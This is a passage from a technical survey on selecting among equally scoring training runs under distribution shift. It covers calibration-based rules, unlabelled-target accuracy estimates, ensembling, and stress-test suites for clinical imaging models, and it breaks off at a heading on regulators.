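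The biased classifier must still make mistakes, because if it fits the training data too well, the inferred groups reveal little beyond ordinary accuracy. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) also inferred groups from a trained model, and found that even a random linear layer on top of its features could sometimes divide the data usefully.

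Differences between papers can be mistaken for effects of group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 72.6% without group labels in validation and 86.7% with them. But the lower figure matches the result from *Just Train Twice*, which used group labels to tune its ERM baseline. The gap may therefore come more from different hyperparameter searches than from different selection rules.

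In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) select models by worst-class accuracy. Their method retrains the last layer, giving extra weight to mistakes the model is uncertain about. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of DFR, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data and uses group labels for selection.

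| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential Alignment, no group labels | 92.2 | 84.4 | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

The two methods differ in training as well as selection, so the table does not isolate the value of the labels. Results for another method, BAM, come closer. BAM scored 71.2% on MultiNLI with group labels in validation and 70.8% without them, and it scored 79.3% on CivilComments either way. However, researchers have known the groups in these benchmarks for years, and unlike Zaveri, none of these studies froze its selection rule before testing it on new datasets.

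*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds when selecting by average validation accuracy, compared with 90.9% when using group labels. The standard Waterbirds validation set divides each kind of bird about equally between the two backgrounds, so groups that are rare in training count heavily in its average. This may explain why the paper does not report the large losses that Idrissi and colleagues found. The paper limits its conclusion to validation data that represent the test data, and collecting such data can require knowing which groups are rare.

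## Breaking ties without labels from the target

Even without group labels or data from another site, tied models can be compared on the training domains by measures other than accuracy, such as how well a model's probabilities match its error rate. Unlabelled examples from the target may also be available, since hospitals collect scans before anyone labels them. Another option is to combine the tied models instead of choosing one.

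### A limit on rules that use only the training domains

The proof by Liu and colleagues that no rule using only the training domains can pick the best model for every target needs just two targets:

1. Take two checkpoints, A and B, that give different answers for some image. A labels it a tumour and B labels it healthy.
2. Imagine a target that contains only this image, with "tumour" as the correct label. A scores 100% and B scores 0%.
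3. Imagine another target that contains only the same image, with "healthy" as the correct label. Now B scores 100% and A scores 0%.
4. The training data are identical in both cases, so the rule makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one.

Choosing at random does not help. If the rule picks A with probability p, it is right with probability p on one target and 1 − p on the other, so it can't always be right on both. Unlabelled target data would not help either, because both targets contain the same image.

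The proof allows any target, however strange, so training data may still be informative about the shifts that occur in practice.

### Calibration across training domains

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) proposed using calibration to choose between models. Suppose a model gives some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model may be relying on a feature whose relationship to illness differs between hospitals.

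In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so a classifier that uses only colour can at best report 85% confidence, which is 5 points off in each. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so it can be perfectly calibrated. Selecting by calibration error therefore picks the shape classifier, even though the colour classifier is more accurate in both training domains. If colour had been equally reliable in both, calibration error would not have separated the two classifiers.

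A model can be perfectly calibrated on a single domain and still be useless, for example if it gives every patient the average rate of illness. Wald and colleagues therefore set a minimum in-distribution accuracy and, among the models that meet it, choose the one with the lowest calibration error, averaged over the training domains. They recalibrate every candidate first, because a simple correction can often repair poor calibration.

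They tested this rule on 300 Colored MNIST models. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy gave a model that scored 85.4% on the training domains and 11.0% on the reversed domain. When they set the minimum accuracy slightly below 75%, their rule chose a model that scored 65.0% on the reversed domain. That model was about 10 points worse in-distribution, so a tolerance of half a point would have excluded it, and the experiment concerns structural conflict rather than ties.

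Wald and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier calibrated in every training domain generally does not rely on spurious features, provided the features are normally distributed. The result requires more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, so three hospitals would be enough for only one such feature. They treat the theorem as motivation for using the rule with deep networks, not as a full justification.

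### Calibration among tied checkpoints

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to near-ties within a training run. Their rule has four steps:

1. Keep the checkpoints whose accuracy on the training domains is within 0.5 points of the run's best.
2. Measure each checkpoint's log loss and class-wise calibration error on held-out data from those domains. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes cost the most. Class-wise calibration error compares probabilities with outcomes separately for each class.
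3. Rescale each measure so that the best remaining checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1.
4. Take the larger of each checkpoint's two scores and choose the checkpoint for which it is smallest.

Here is the rule applied to four invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Log loss (rescaled) | Calibration error (rescaled) | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 0.40 (1.00) | 2.0 (1.00) | 1.00 |
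| B | 89.8% | 0.34 (0.40) | 1.2 (0.00) | 0.40 |
| C | 89.6% | 0.30 (0.00) | 1.8 (0.75) | 0.75 |
| D | 89.3% | Excluded | Excluded | – |

The rule chooses B, while ordinary validation would choose A.

The accuracy limit in the first step is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose OfficeHome checkpoints by calibration error alone, they got step 0, before any training on the task, in about 95% of runs. Target accuracy was 2.6% with one version of calibration error and 1.9% with the class-wise version. An untrained classifier gives each of OfficeHome's 65 classes a probability of about 1.5% and is right about 1.5% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy almost perfectly. Log loss doesn't have this problem because it penalises a low probability for the correct label. Choosing by log loss alone gave a target accuracy of 60.4%, against 60.9% for ordinary validation.

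The team chose the two measures and the 0.5-point tolerance using PACS, then evaluated the rule on 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Compared with choosing the checkpoint with the best training-domain accuracy, the rule improved the predicted probabilities on the target, lowering log loss by 0.030 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.048). Its effect on target accuracy is uncertain, because the estimated change of +0.213 points has an interval that includes zero (−0.059 to +0.502). The team had not decided in advance how to combine the two scores, so this part of the test is exploratory.

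The rule also lowered target accuracy in many runs, which the average does not show. Of all 540 runs, including those on PACS, 391 had more than one eligible checkpoint, and the rule changed the choice in 264 of these. Target accuracy fell in 118 of those 264 runs (45%). It fell by at least a point in 76, which is 14.1% of all runs but 29% of the runs where the choice changed.

Better probabilities still matter when doctors act on predicted risks, but temperature scaling is a simpler way to get them. It divides a model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on the training domains, which changes the model's confidence but not its answers. In a separate comparison, temperature scaling reduced the log loss of ordinarily selected checkpoints from 2.183 to 1.950, and that of checkpoints selected by the new rule from 2.190 to 1.969, so the rule did not improve log loss there.

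### Curvature and activations

Some measures need only the trained network and its training data. A long-standing idea is that a network generalises better if it has reached a "flat" minimum, where small changes to its weights barely raise the training loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature around that minimum. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions.

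Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether such measures could replace validation on their biological tasks. They also designed a cheaper measure based on activations, the outputs of the network's hidden units. For a batch of b training examples and a network with L hidden layers, it is

(1/L) Σ ‖Aₗ‖² / (b × wₗ),

where ‖Aₗ‖² is the sum of the squared activations in layer l and wₗ is the number of units in that layer. The final score is the highest value over all batches. A mathematical bound that links activations to the curvature of the last layer motivated this measure, but the bound does not guarantee that it ranks different networks correctly.

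For each measure, the team chose the lowest-scoring network from a pool of 48. The table shows average results on the deployment data after the team removed networks that had mostly stopped working.

| Task | Validation loss | Activation measure | Largest eigenvalue | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug absorption, new molecular structures (error) | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.442 | 0.443 |
| Fat solubility, mismatched validation (error) | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.673 |
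| Protein fitness beyond the training range (rank correlation) | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.312 |
| Response to unseen drugs (correlation) | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.480 |

Lower errors and higher correlations are better. The activation measure roughly matched validation on the molecular tasks, where validation ranked models fairly well. It gave no improvement on the last two tasks, where validation ranked models poorly. On the protein task, choosing the model with the lowest curvature was worse than choosing at random.

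As with calibration, a network that has learned almost nothing can get a low score. On another protein task, 99.8% of the hidden units in the typical network chosen by the activation measure always output zero, and the predictions were practically constant. Before the team removed the faulty networks, the measure still beat validation in all 20 repetitions, because predicting the training average happened to give a low error on that task, even though a constant prediction can't be used to tell which protein is better.

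Nagarsekar and colleagues explain why a useful signal can still lead to a poor choice of model. The generalisation gap is a model's deployment loss minus its training loss. The activation measure correlated with this gap on the molecular tasks, but a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher deployment loss. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30 has a deployment loss of 0.40, while one with a training loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.15 has a deployment loss of 0.45.

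This objection is weaker for runs with equal training loss, since the run with the smaller gap then also has the lower deployment loss. A measure of the gap might therefore work better among such runs than in these pools, where the candidates differed in five settings. The developer would still need to know whether high or low values of the measure go with lower deployment loss. On the protein task in the table, networks of the same architecture tended to have lower deployment loss when their minima were sharper (the correlation between curvature and deployment loss was −0.76).

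### What unlabelled target data can add

Unlabelled target examples show the developer which inputs the model will receive. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for networks that approximate physical simulations, uses them for importance-weighted validation. This method estimates the target error as

average of β(x) × loss(x) over labelled training-domain examples,

where β(x) is how common input x is in the target divided by how common it is in the training domains.

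Reweighting can break a tie, as in this invented example. Two-thirds of the patients in the training domains are young, and two-thirds of those in the target are old.

| Run | Young patients | Old patients | Training domains | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B | 88% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

The method assumes that patients with the same inputs have the same probability of disease in the training and target domains. It also requires the training domains to contain every kind of input found in the target. Images from a new type of camera may have no counterpart in the training domains, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

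*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on the target. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on in-distribution validation data. The developer finds the confidence threshold that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.7. If 80% of the unlabelled target examples exceed 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 80%.

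When two runs tie at 90%, this method favours the one whose confidence falls less on the target. The ranking is right if each run's confidence drops on the examples it gets wrong. Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate works in a simple setting with one feature that always predicts the label and one spurious feature. In that setting, the model's confidence drops when the two features conflict.

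The method fails on Colored MNIST. The reversed domain contains the same two colours in the same proportions, so a classifier that uses only colour stays just as confident. Its estimated accuracy remains 85% while its true accuracy is 10%, and the method ranks it above the shape classifier at 75%. More generally, Garg and colleagues proved that labelled training data and unlabelled target data determine target accuracy only if further assumptions fix how labels depend on inputs in the target.

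In their experiments, one version of the estimate had an average error of 0.8 points on new ImageNet photographs, 2.7 on later satellite images, and 18.3 on a dataset with unfamiliar kinds of object. An error shared by every run does not change their order. The experiments mainly kept the model fixed and varied the target, so they do not show how much the error varies between runs. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3 points across ten tied runs and is independent of the runs' true accuracies, which have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy is then 2 / √(2² + 3²), or 0.55. Choosing by the estimate has an expected gain of 1.7 points, compared with 3.08 for a perfect ranking.

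Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, treat ranking many models on one target as a separate task from estimating one model's accuracy on many targets. Because a model can be confident just by putting nearly everything in one class, they measure both confidence and how widely the predictions spread across classes. The best measure in their tests was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which is high when predictions are both confident and varied. It stayed reliable when classes were moderately unbalanced, but measures of this kind can be less reliable when the imbalance is severe, as with rare diseases, where a good model should put most patients in one class.

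### Agreement between runs

Another method estimates a model's error from how often two runs of the same training procedure give different answers on the target. This produces one number for the pair, so it cannot show which run is better. With more runs, the developer can take the majority answer on each example as a reference and score each run by how often it agrees.

For a task with two classes, suppose the reference is right on a share m of the target examples. Let a be a run's accuracy where the reference is right and b its accuracy where the reference is wrong. Then

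accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × b

agreement = m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − b).

When a run is right and the majority is wrong, the run's accuracy rises but its agreement with the majority falls. If the majority's answers are 95% accurate, a run's accuracy and agreement differ by at most 5 points. The method can fail badly if most runs share a mistake. The 100 BERT runs averaged 19% accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped, so the majority's answer must have been wrong on at least 62% of those sentences. The best run, at 66% accuracy, would probably have scored poorly on agreement.

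Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results on medical images in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. They chose among models trained on labelled scans from one source and unlabelled scans from the target. For each of seven transfers between brain-scan or chest X-ray collections, they had 1,350 candidate checkpoints from nine training methods with three settings each.

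The team used existing scores that need no target labels to shortlist checkpoints from each training method. They averaged the shortlisted checkpoints' predictions to get a reference answer for each target scan, then chose the checkpoint whose predictions agreed most with those answers. The table gives the average target accuracy.

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error on labelled source data | 80.7% |
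| Best single score | 81.5% |
| Agreement with the average of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
| Agreement with the average of nominated checkpoints | 84.5% |
| Oracle | 90.8% |

The full method came first in five of the seven transfers. Half of its 3-point lead over the best single score remained when the reference was a plain average of all checkpoints, so agreement helps even without the nominations. The oracle's lead is probably overstated. Two of the brain collections have only about 400 and 500 scans, and each test used a fifth of a collection, so the highest of 1,350 scores is partly due to chance.

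These candidates were far more varied than tied runs. Agreement can make it easy to reject a checkpoint that has failed to adapt to the target, but runs that differ only in their seed may share most of their mistakes.

A developer who can label a few target examples can use active model selection instead. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) takes this approach and notes that label-free scores rest on an assumed correlation with accuracy. Only examples on which two tied runs give different answers can show which run is more accurate. If the runs agree on 90% of the target examples, the developer can label a sample of the other 10%.

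### Combining runs instead of choosing one

A developer who cannot rank the tied runs can average their predictions. For squared error, this is never worse than the average run:

error of the average prediction = average error of the runs − variance of their predictions.

The benefit is largest where the runs disagree, and tied runs often disagree under shift. In the earlier example with two interchangeable features, a model with weight w₂ on the unstable feature had an extra error of w₂² × v in the new domain. Suppose the tied runs have values of w₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1.

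| Model used | Average extra error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.33v | 0.30v |
| Average of ten runs | 0.26v | 0.09v |

Averaging ten runs reduces the expected error by about a fifth and the variation by more than two-thirds. But almost half of the individual runs would still beat the average, so a good selection rule could do better. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that every run makes, such as the reward models' shared preference for lists.

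Averaging weights instead of predictions produces a single network, which takes no more compute to use than a network from one run. Averaging weights can fail for networks from different runs, because the network halfway between two good ones may be bad. Checkpoints from the same run are usually close enough to average. SWAD averages over a stretch of training, so the developer doesn't have to choose one checkpoint but must still choose between runs.

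Liu and colleagues tested an approximation of SWAD on 180 OfficeHome runs, using checkpoints saved every 100 steps instead of every step.

| Method | Target accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on the training domains | 60.85% | 2.121 |
| Their calibration rule | 60.97% | 2.116 |
| Averaged weights | 62.62% | 2.003 |

Averaging gained 1.8 points over ordinary selection, much more than the calibration rule did. Many networks store running statistics of their activations, which become inaccurate when the weights are averaged, so the team recomputed them from 500 batches of training data. When they skipped this step, accuracy fell to 48.36%. They did not recompute the statistics for the single checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from averaging alone.

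Ensemble of Averages, which Arpit and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines both kinds of averaging. Liu and colleagues describe it as keeping a moving average of the weights within each run, then combining the predictions of several independent runs. The result depends less on any one checkpoint or seed. If the developer already has the tied runs, the method may need no extra training, but an ensemble of ten needs about ten times as much computation for every prediction as a single model.

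Selection can also improve an ensemble. In the two-feature example, the average of a very large number of runs has an extra error of v/4. If a stress test removed every run with a weight above one half, averaging the remaining runs would reduce the extra error to v/16.

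## Stress-test suites before clinical deployment

In the two-feature example, a stress test improved an ensemble by removing the runs that relied most on the unstable feature. To do the same for a clinical model, a developer must decide which behaviours to test, what data to use and what score counts as a failure. Several teams have proposed suites of such tests for medical models, but *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (2025), a review, notes a lack of consensus on what stress testing includes.

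### From crash tests to specifications

In *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Eche, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) explained underspecification to radiologists and described how to build a stress test by either altering the test images or dividing the test set into groups. They want such tests to become as standard in radiology as crash tests are for cars. Crash-testing a few cars is enough to assess the rest because cars of one model are nearly identical, but two training runs of one procedure can behave very differently. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the run tested, and a retrained model needs a new test.

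Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Choose changes that resemble differences in how clinics take images. They used contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur and gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the mid-tones.
2. Apply each change to the test images at six levels of severity.
3. Measure AUROC, and also the true and false positive rates at a fixed decision threshold.
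4. Repeat the measurements for each disease and patient group.

A DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer recognised disease-free images almost equally well on unaltered chest X-rays from the Stanford collection, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 in every group. On the altered images, AUROC mostly stayed steady for both models, but the DenseNet's true and false positive rates changed much more than the transformer's.

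This can happen because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' average 1.59, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. At a threshold of 0.8, the model flags 79% of the sick and 21% of the healthy. If brighter images raise every score by 0.5, the AUROC is still 0.87, but the model flags 90% of the sick and 38% of the healthy. A suite should therefore test decisions at the threshold the clinic will use.

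Islam and colleagues also found that the transformer lost much of its stability without pretraining on ImageNet, and that some changes affected under-represented groups, such as Black patients, more than other groups. They compared network designs, so their results don't show how much training runs of the same design differ.

Hospitals differ in more than the brightness and blur of their images. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a generative model to edit chest X-rays, simulating changes in how a hospital takes images, which patients it treats and how a disease appears. Such edits can go wrong when a disease and its treatment usually appear together. For example, if most patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, an edit meant to remove the disease may erase the drain too. RadEdit uses masks to mark which parts of the image may change and which must stay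 the same.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) focus on large pretrained models that can do many medical jobs. They ask developers to write a robustness specification, which lists the situations that matter most for one job. Their example for an assistant that writes MRI reports includes images from the four largest scanner makers, common imaging faults, conversations of up to 15 turns, and images that are not MRI scans. Their example for a pharmacy chatbot includes missing patient information, drug interactions, and requests for drugs it is not allowed to supply. The developer then turns each item into a few quantitative tests.

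Xian and colleagues criticise robustness tests that limit how far an input may be from the original, measured in edited characters or total pixel change. The limit makes mathematical guarantees easier, but it allows many inputs that would never occur in a clinic. Of the more than 50 models they examined, 31.4% had no robustness tests. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is hard to interpret when nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had tests on data from outside sites. They list model selection among the uses of a specification, but their two examples include no pass marks.

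Some required behaviours come directly from clinical knowledge. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, using records of 85,432 patients. Clinicians expect predicted survival never to rise as the cancer stage worsens, all else being equal. A neural network and a model made of decision trees, both trained on the same data, broke this rule in different ways. A developer can run this test without labels by changing the stage in a patient's record to a worse one and checking whether predicted survival rises.

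Vallon and colleagues then surveyed clinicians about which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and built these rules into the tree model as constraints without reducing its performance. A developer who can build in a requirement this way does not need to search for a run that happens to meet it.

### What the tests have found

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested models that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did. A US veterans' hospital had photographed 79 of the lesions more than once in a single visit. For 24 of them (30%), the main model's answer changed from one photograph to another. Rotating or flipping an image, or changing its brightness or contrast, also made answers inconsistent for 16 of 101 lesions from that hospital. Across all the test sets, such changes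 caused wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

The training images had included these same kinds of change, and each model averaged the predictions of five networks, but neither precaution was enough. Three other models, trained on different parts of the data, gave similar results, so choosing among the four would probably not have solved the problem.

The main model was also too confident. It was right 77.2% of the time on the veterans' photographs, although its performance on validation data implied 90.7%. Its confidence that an image showed melanoma was as high for two skin conditions absent from its training data as for real melanomas.

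Bone-age models estimate a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested the winner of a 2017 competition, and AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) reported their first results. The model's error was about the same on 1,202 images from an outside collection as on 1,425 from the competition. But when the team turned the images upside down, the average error rose from 6.9 months to 45.2, a weakness that ordinary external validation did not reveal. *Stress-Testing Deep Learning Models* (2024), a summary of the published study, reports that 15 of 21 image changes significantly increased the error.

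A representative of the model's developer asked how often such changes occur in practice. The presenter agreed that some were extreme but said rotated images are not unusual and milder changes also caused errors. How much a failure matters depends partly on whether anyone would notice the cause. A technician or a simple program can catch an upside-down image of a hand, but both may miss a slight change in contrast.

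Stress tests for medical language models usually change the wording of a case. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on 240 clinical cases with six kinds of change to the narrative. All seven did well on the clean versions, but their performance diverged sharply on the altered ones. Further training on medical text made models less logically stable, less fair and worse at extracting information.

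Shen and colleagues also found that a broken model can pass a stability test. Quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory, seldom changed their answers under stress, which hid a collapse in their performance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is stable, so a suite has to check correctness as well as consistency.

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tests whether nine language models give up correct answers under pressure in clinical conversations. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) argues more broadly for structured stress testing because leaderboard scores hide such weaknesses. Both studies compare different models, but the puzzle experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that developers should also compare repeated training runs of the same model.

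### A suite for a retinal screening model

The ten retinal models that D'Amour and colleagues trained performed differently on photographs from a new type of camera. Suppose a developer has several such runs that score the same on in-distribution data, and wants to choose one to flag patients with diabetic eye disease for referral to a specialist. The table shows a possible stress-test suite, with invented numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the model flags.

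| Required behaviour | Data | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detect disease on a new type of camera | 400 labelled diseased eyes from that camera | Sensitivity of at least 90% |
| Avoid needless referrals on that camera | 600 labelled healthy eyes | At most 15% flagged |
| Work equally well for two patient groups | 200 labelled diseased eyes per group | Sensitivity gap of at most 5 points |
| Give the same answer for repeat photographs | 300 eyes photographed twice, no diagnosis needed | At most 5% of answers change |
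| Tolerate slight blur and poor lighting | Altered copies of labelled photographs | Sensitivity falls by at most 2 points |
| Refer unreadable photographs to a person | 200 photographs that experts could not grade | At least 95% referred |

Passing any one test is not enough. A model that never flags anyone would pass the repeat-photograph test but fail on sensitivity. A model that sends every photograph to a person would pass the last test but be useless, so the developer should also limit how many readable photographs the model may refuse.

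The pass marks depend on how much data there is. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both patient groups and each group has 200 diseased eyes, the measured gap has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 3 points. The model would then exceed the 5-point limit by chance about 10% of the time. With 800 diseased eyes per group, it would almost never exceed the limit.

Adding tests also increases the chance of rejecting a good model. If such a model has a 95% chance of passing each of six tests, and the results are independent, it passes all six only 74% of the time. Developers should state why they need each added test and collect enough data for it.

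Now suppose that three tied runs pass all but the tests below without difficulty.

| Test | Pass mark | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the new camera | At least 90% | 95% | 91% | 87% |
| Gap between patient groups | At most 5 points | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Answers changed on repeat photographs | At most 5% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

Only run B passes every test, although it doesn't have the best score on any of them. Averaging the scores would let run A's high sensitivity make up for its large gap between groups, which is unacceptable if the developer considers each behaviour necessary. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to relax one that a favourite run has just missed.

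If run B did not exist, the developer could label more eyes for the failed tests and score both remaining runs on them to see whether either failure was due to chance. Training more runs might produce one that passes. The average of A and C might also pass, but it is a new model and would have to go through the whole suite. The developer could also release run C only for the cameras in the training data, if it passes the tests on those cameras. If several runs passed every test, the developer could choose the one that scores best on the test closest to the intended use, or average them and test the result.

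### Choosing, gating and reporting

A developer can use a stress-test suite to choose a training run, to decide whether the chosen run is good enough to release (gating), or to tell hospitals how it behaves (reporting). These uses have different data requirements.

A stress test used to choose among training runs can be much harder than real use, as long as it ranks the runs correctly. A test used to decide whether a model is safe to deploy must also estimate accurately how well the model will perform in real use. If real cameras lower sensitivity by 6 points and artificially darkened photographs lower it by only 2, the test may rank every run correctly and still let an unsafe model through. When the results are reported to hospitals, the range of conditions covered matters most. A hospital with an unusual camera needs the result for that camera, even if it is poor, and needs to know which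 conditions nobody tested.

Using one set of data both to choose and to gate makes the chosen model look better than it is, because the run with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. Let s be the standard deviation of the measurement error in each run's score, and let τ be the standard deviation of the runs' true performance. With ten runs and independent normal errors, the winner's score exceeds its true performance by an average of

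1.54 × s² / √(s² + τ²).

For 400 diseased eyes and a sensitivity near 90%, s is 1.5 points. If the runs are equal, τ is zero and the overstatement is 2.3 points. If τ is also 1.5 points, the overstatement falls to 1.6 points.

Testing several runs can let an inadequate one through the gate. Suppose every run has a true sensitivity of 88%, below the 90% pass mark. One run tested on 400 eyes has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. The 73% figure assumes the runs' errors are independent, so it is too high when all the runs are tested on the same patients. Even then, an unusually easy set of patients makes every run look better than it is.

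*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) found that the bias from over-fitting in model selection is often as large as the differences between the learning methods that researchers want to compare.

The simplest remedy is to keep separate data for selection and confirmation:

1. Before testing any run, divide the suite's data by patient, and preferably by hospital, into a selection set and a confirmation set.
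2. Use the selection set as often as needed to compare runs and set the decision threshold.
3. Record the chosen run, the threshold and the pass marks.
4. Test that run once on the confirmation set.

If the model fails the confirmation test, the developer should collect new confirmation data before testing a replacement, because changes made in response to the failure may fit the particular patients in the old set. Even with new data, repeated attempts make a chance pass more likely. If each replacement has a true sensitivity of 88% and a 12% chance of passing, five attempts have about a 48% chance of producing a pass. A developer can allow for this by setting a stricter passing mark for each new attempt.

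Splitting the data leaves less for each purpose, which is a serious drawback when diseased eyes are rare. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed another approach in *The reusable holdout*. A program keeps the held-out data hidden and compares each result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added. Each answer reveals little about the hidden data, so analysts can ask many more questions before the answers become unreliable. But the number of questions is still limited, and the noise makes the method less attractive for small clinical datasets. For a single release decision, a confirmation set that nobody has used is easier to explain and audit.

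### Do artificial changes predict real ones?

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared artificial shifts with real ones. They trained 18 models to detect pneumonia, nine on X-rays from Philips scanners and nine on X-rays from IDC scanners. Each set of nine covered three network designs with three seeds each. They tested every model on real X-rays from the other make of scanner and on altered X-rays from the make it was trained on.

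Simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur poorly predicted how a model's performance would change on real images from the other scanner. The performance changes on the altered and real images had a correlation of 0.30 at best. Stammel and colleagues also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as though the other scanner had taken it, while keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. For these images the correlation was 0.93.

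That high correlation is less helpful for choosing a run than it seems. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the generated images predicted the right direction for all 18 models. If every model followed that pattern, predicting the direction is enough to put 81 of the 153 possible pairs of models in the right order. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it would be 81/153, or 0.53, even if the test ranked the nine models for each scanner no better than chance. The reported value was 0.49. The generated images therefore predicted which scanner would lower performance, but apparently not which of its nine models would lose the least.

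The results were better when the team trained on one sex and tested on the other. Kendall's τ was 0.70, which is possible only if the generated images also ranked the models fairly well both from male to female and from female to male (an average τ of at least 0.36). Some of that agreement may reflect differences between network designs rather than seeds. On mammograms, the generated images usually showed correctly whether performance would rise or fall but underestimated the drop, especially for one scanner, so they would have been an unreliable check before deployment.

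The method also needs images from the new scanner to train the generative model, though not their diagnoses. A developer without such images cannot use it, and one who has some might do better to label a few.

### Training to the test

Once developers know what a suite contains, they can train their models to pass it. Islam and colleagues found that adding brightness, contrast and gamma changes to the training images made models more stable, particularly the DenseNet when tested on those same changes. This is a real improvement if those changes occur in clinics. But passing the test is then weaker evidence that a model can handle other changes, since robustness to one kind of image defect correlates only weakly with robustness to another.

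Training a model to meet a requirement does no harm when the requirement is the goal, as with the rule that predicted survival must not improve as cancer stage advances. The risk is greater when a test stands in for something broader, as when blurred images stand in for images from unfamiliar cameras. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some kinds of change out of training and model selection and using them only to confirm the final choice. Regulators or hospitals could also keep tests that developers never see.

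### Testing at each hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nature Medicine* that hospitals should replace external validation with repeated local validation. A good result at one outside hospital may not hold at another, as the tumour and X-ray experiments showed, and a model's performance can change as a hospital replaces its scanners or treats different patients. Local tests measure performance at the hospital that will use the model, and repeating them can detect later changes.

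*The Challenge Dataset* describes such a test for medical-imaging models. At the one site studied, the test needed about 400 cases, or 1% of the annual total. The model tested performed worse than its developer had reported, and worse still on difficult cases, where it scored 43.4% on critical findings (interval 27.4% to 59.8%). Experts reviewing the results found dangerous errors, such as a missed case of air leaking into the centre of the chest.

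An interval more than 30 points wide can show that a model is failing, but it cannot separate tied runs. Hospitals also usually receive one finished model, so they can accept it, reject it or adjust its threshold, but they cannot choose another run unless the developer supplies several. Local validation therefore works best as an additional check after a stress-test suite has ruled out the weakest runs.

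Even models that generalise fairly well need local checks. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that most external AUROCs were at least 0.90 but specificity and calibration often worsened. None of the reviewed studies had tested a model prospectively in live clinical use. The review advises hospitals to manage thresholds, patient mix and scanner differences locally.

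### What regulators ask for

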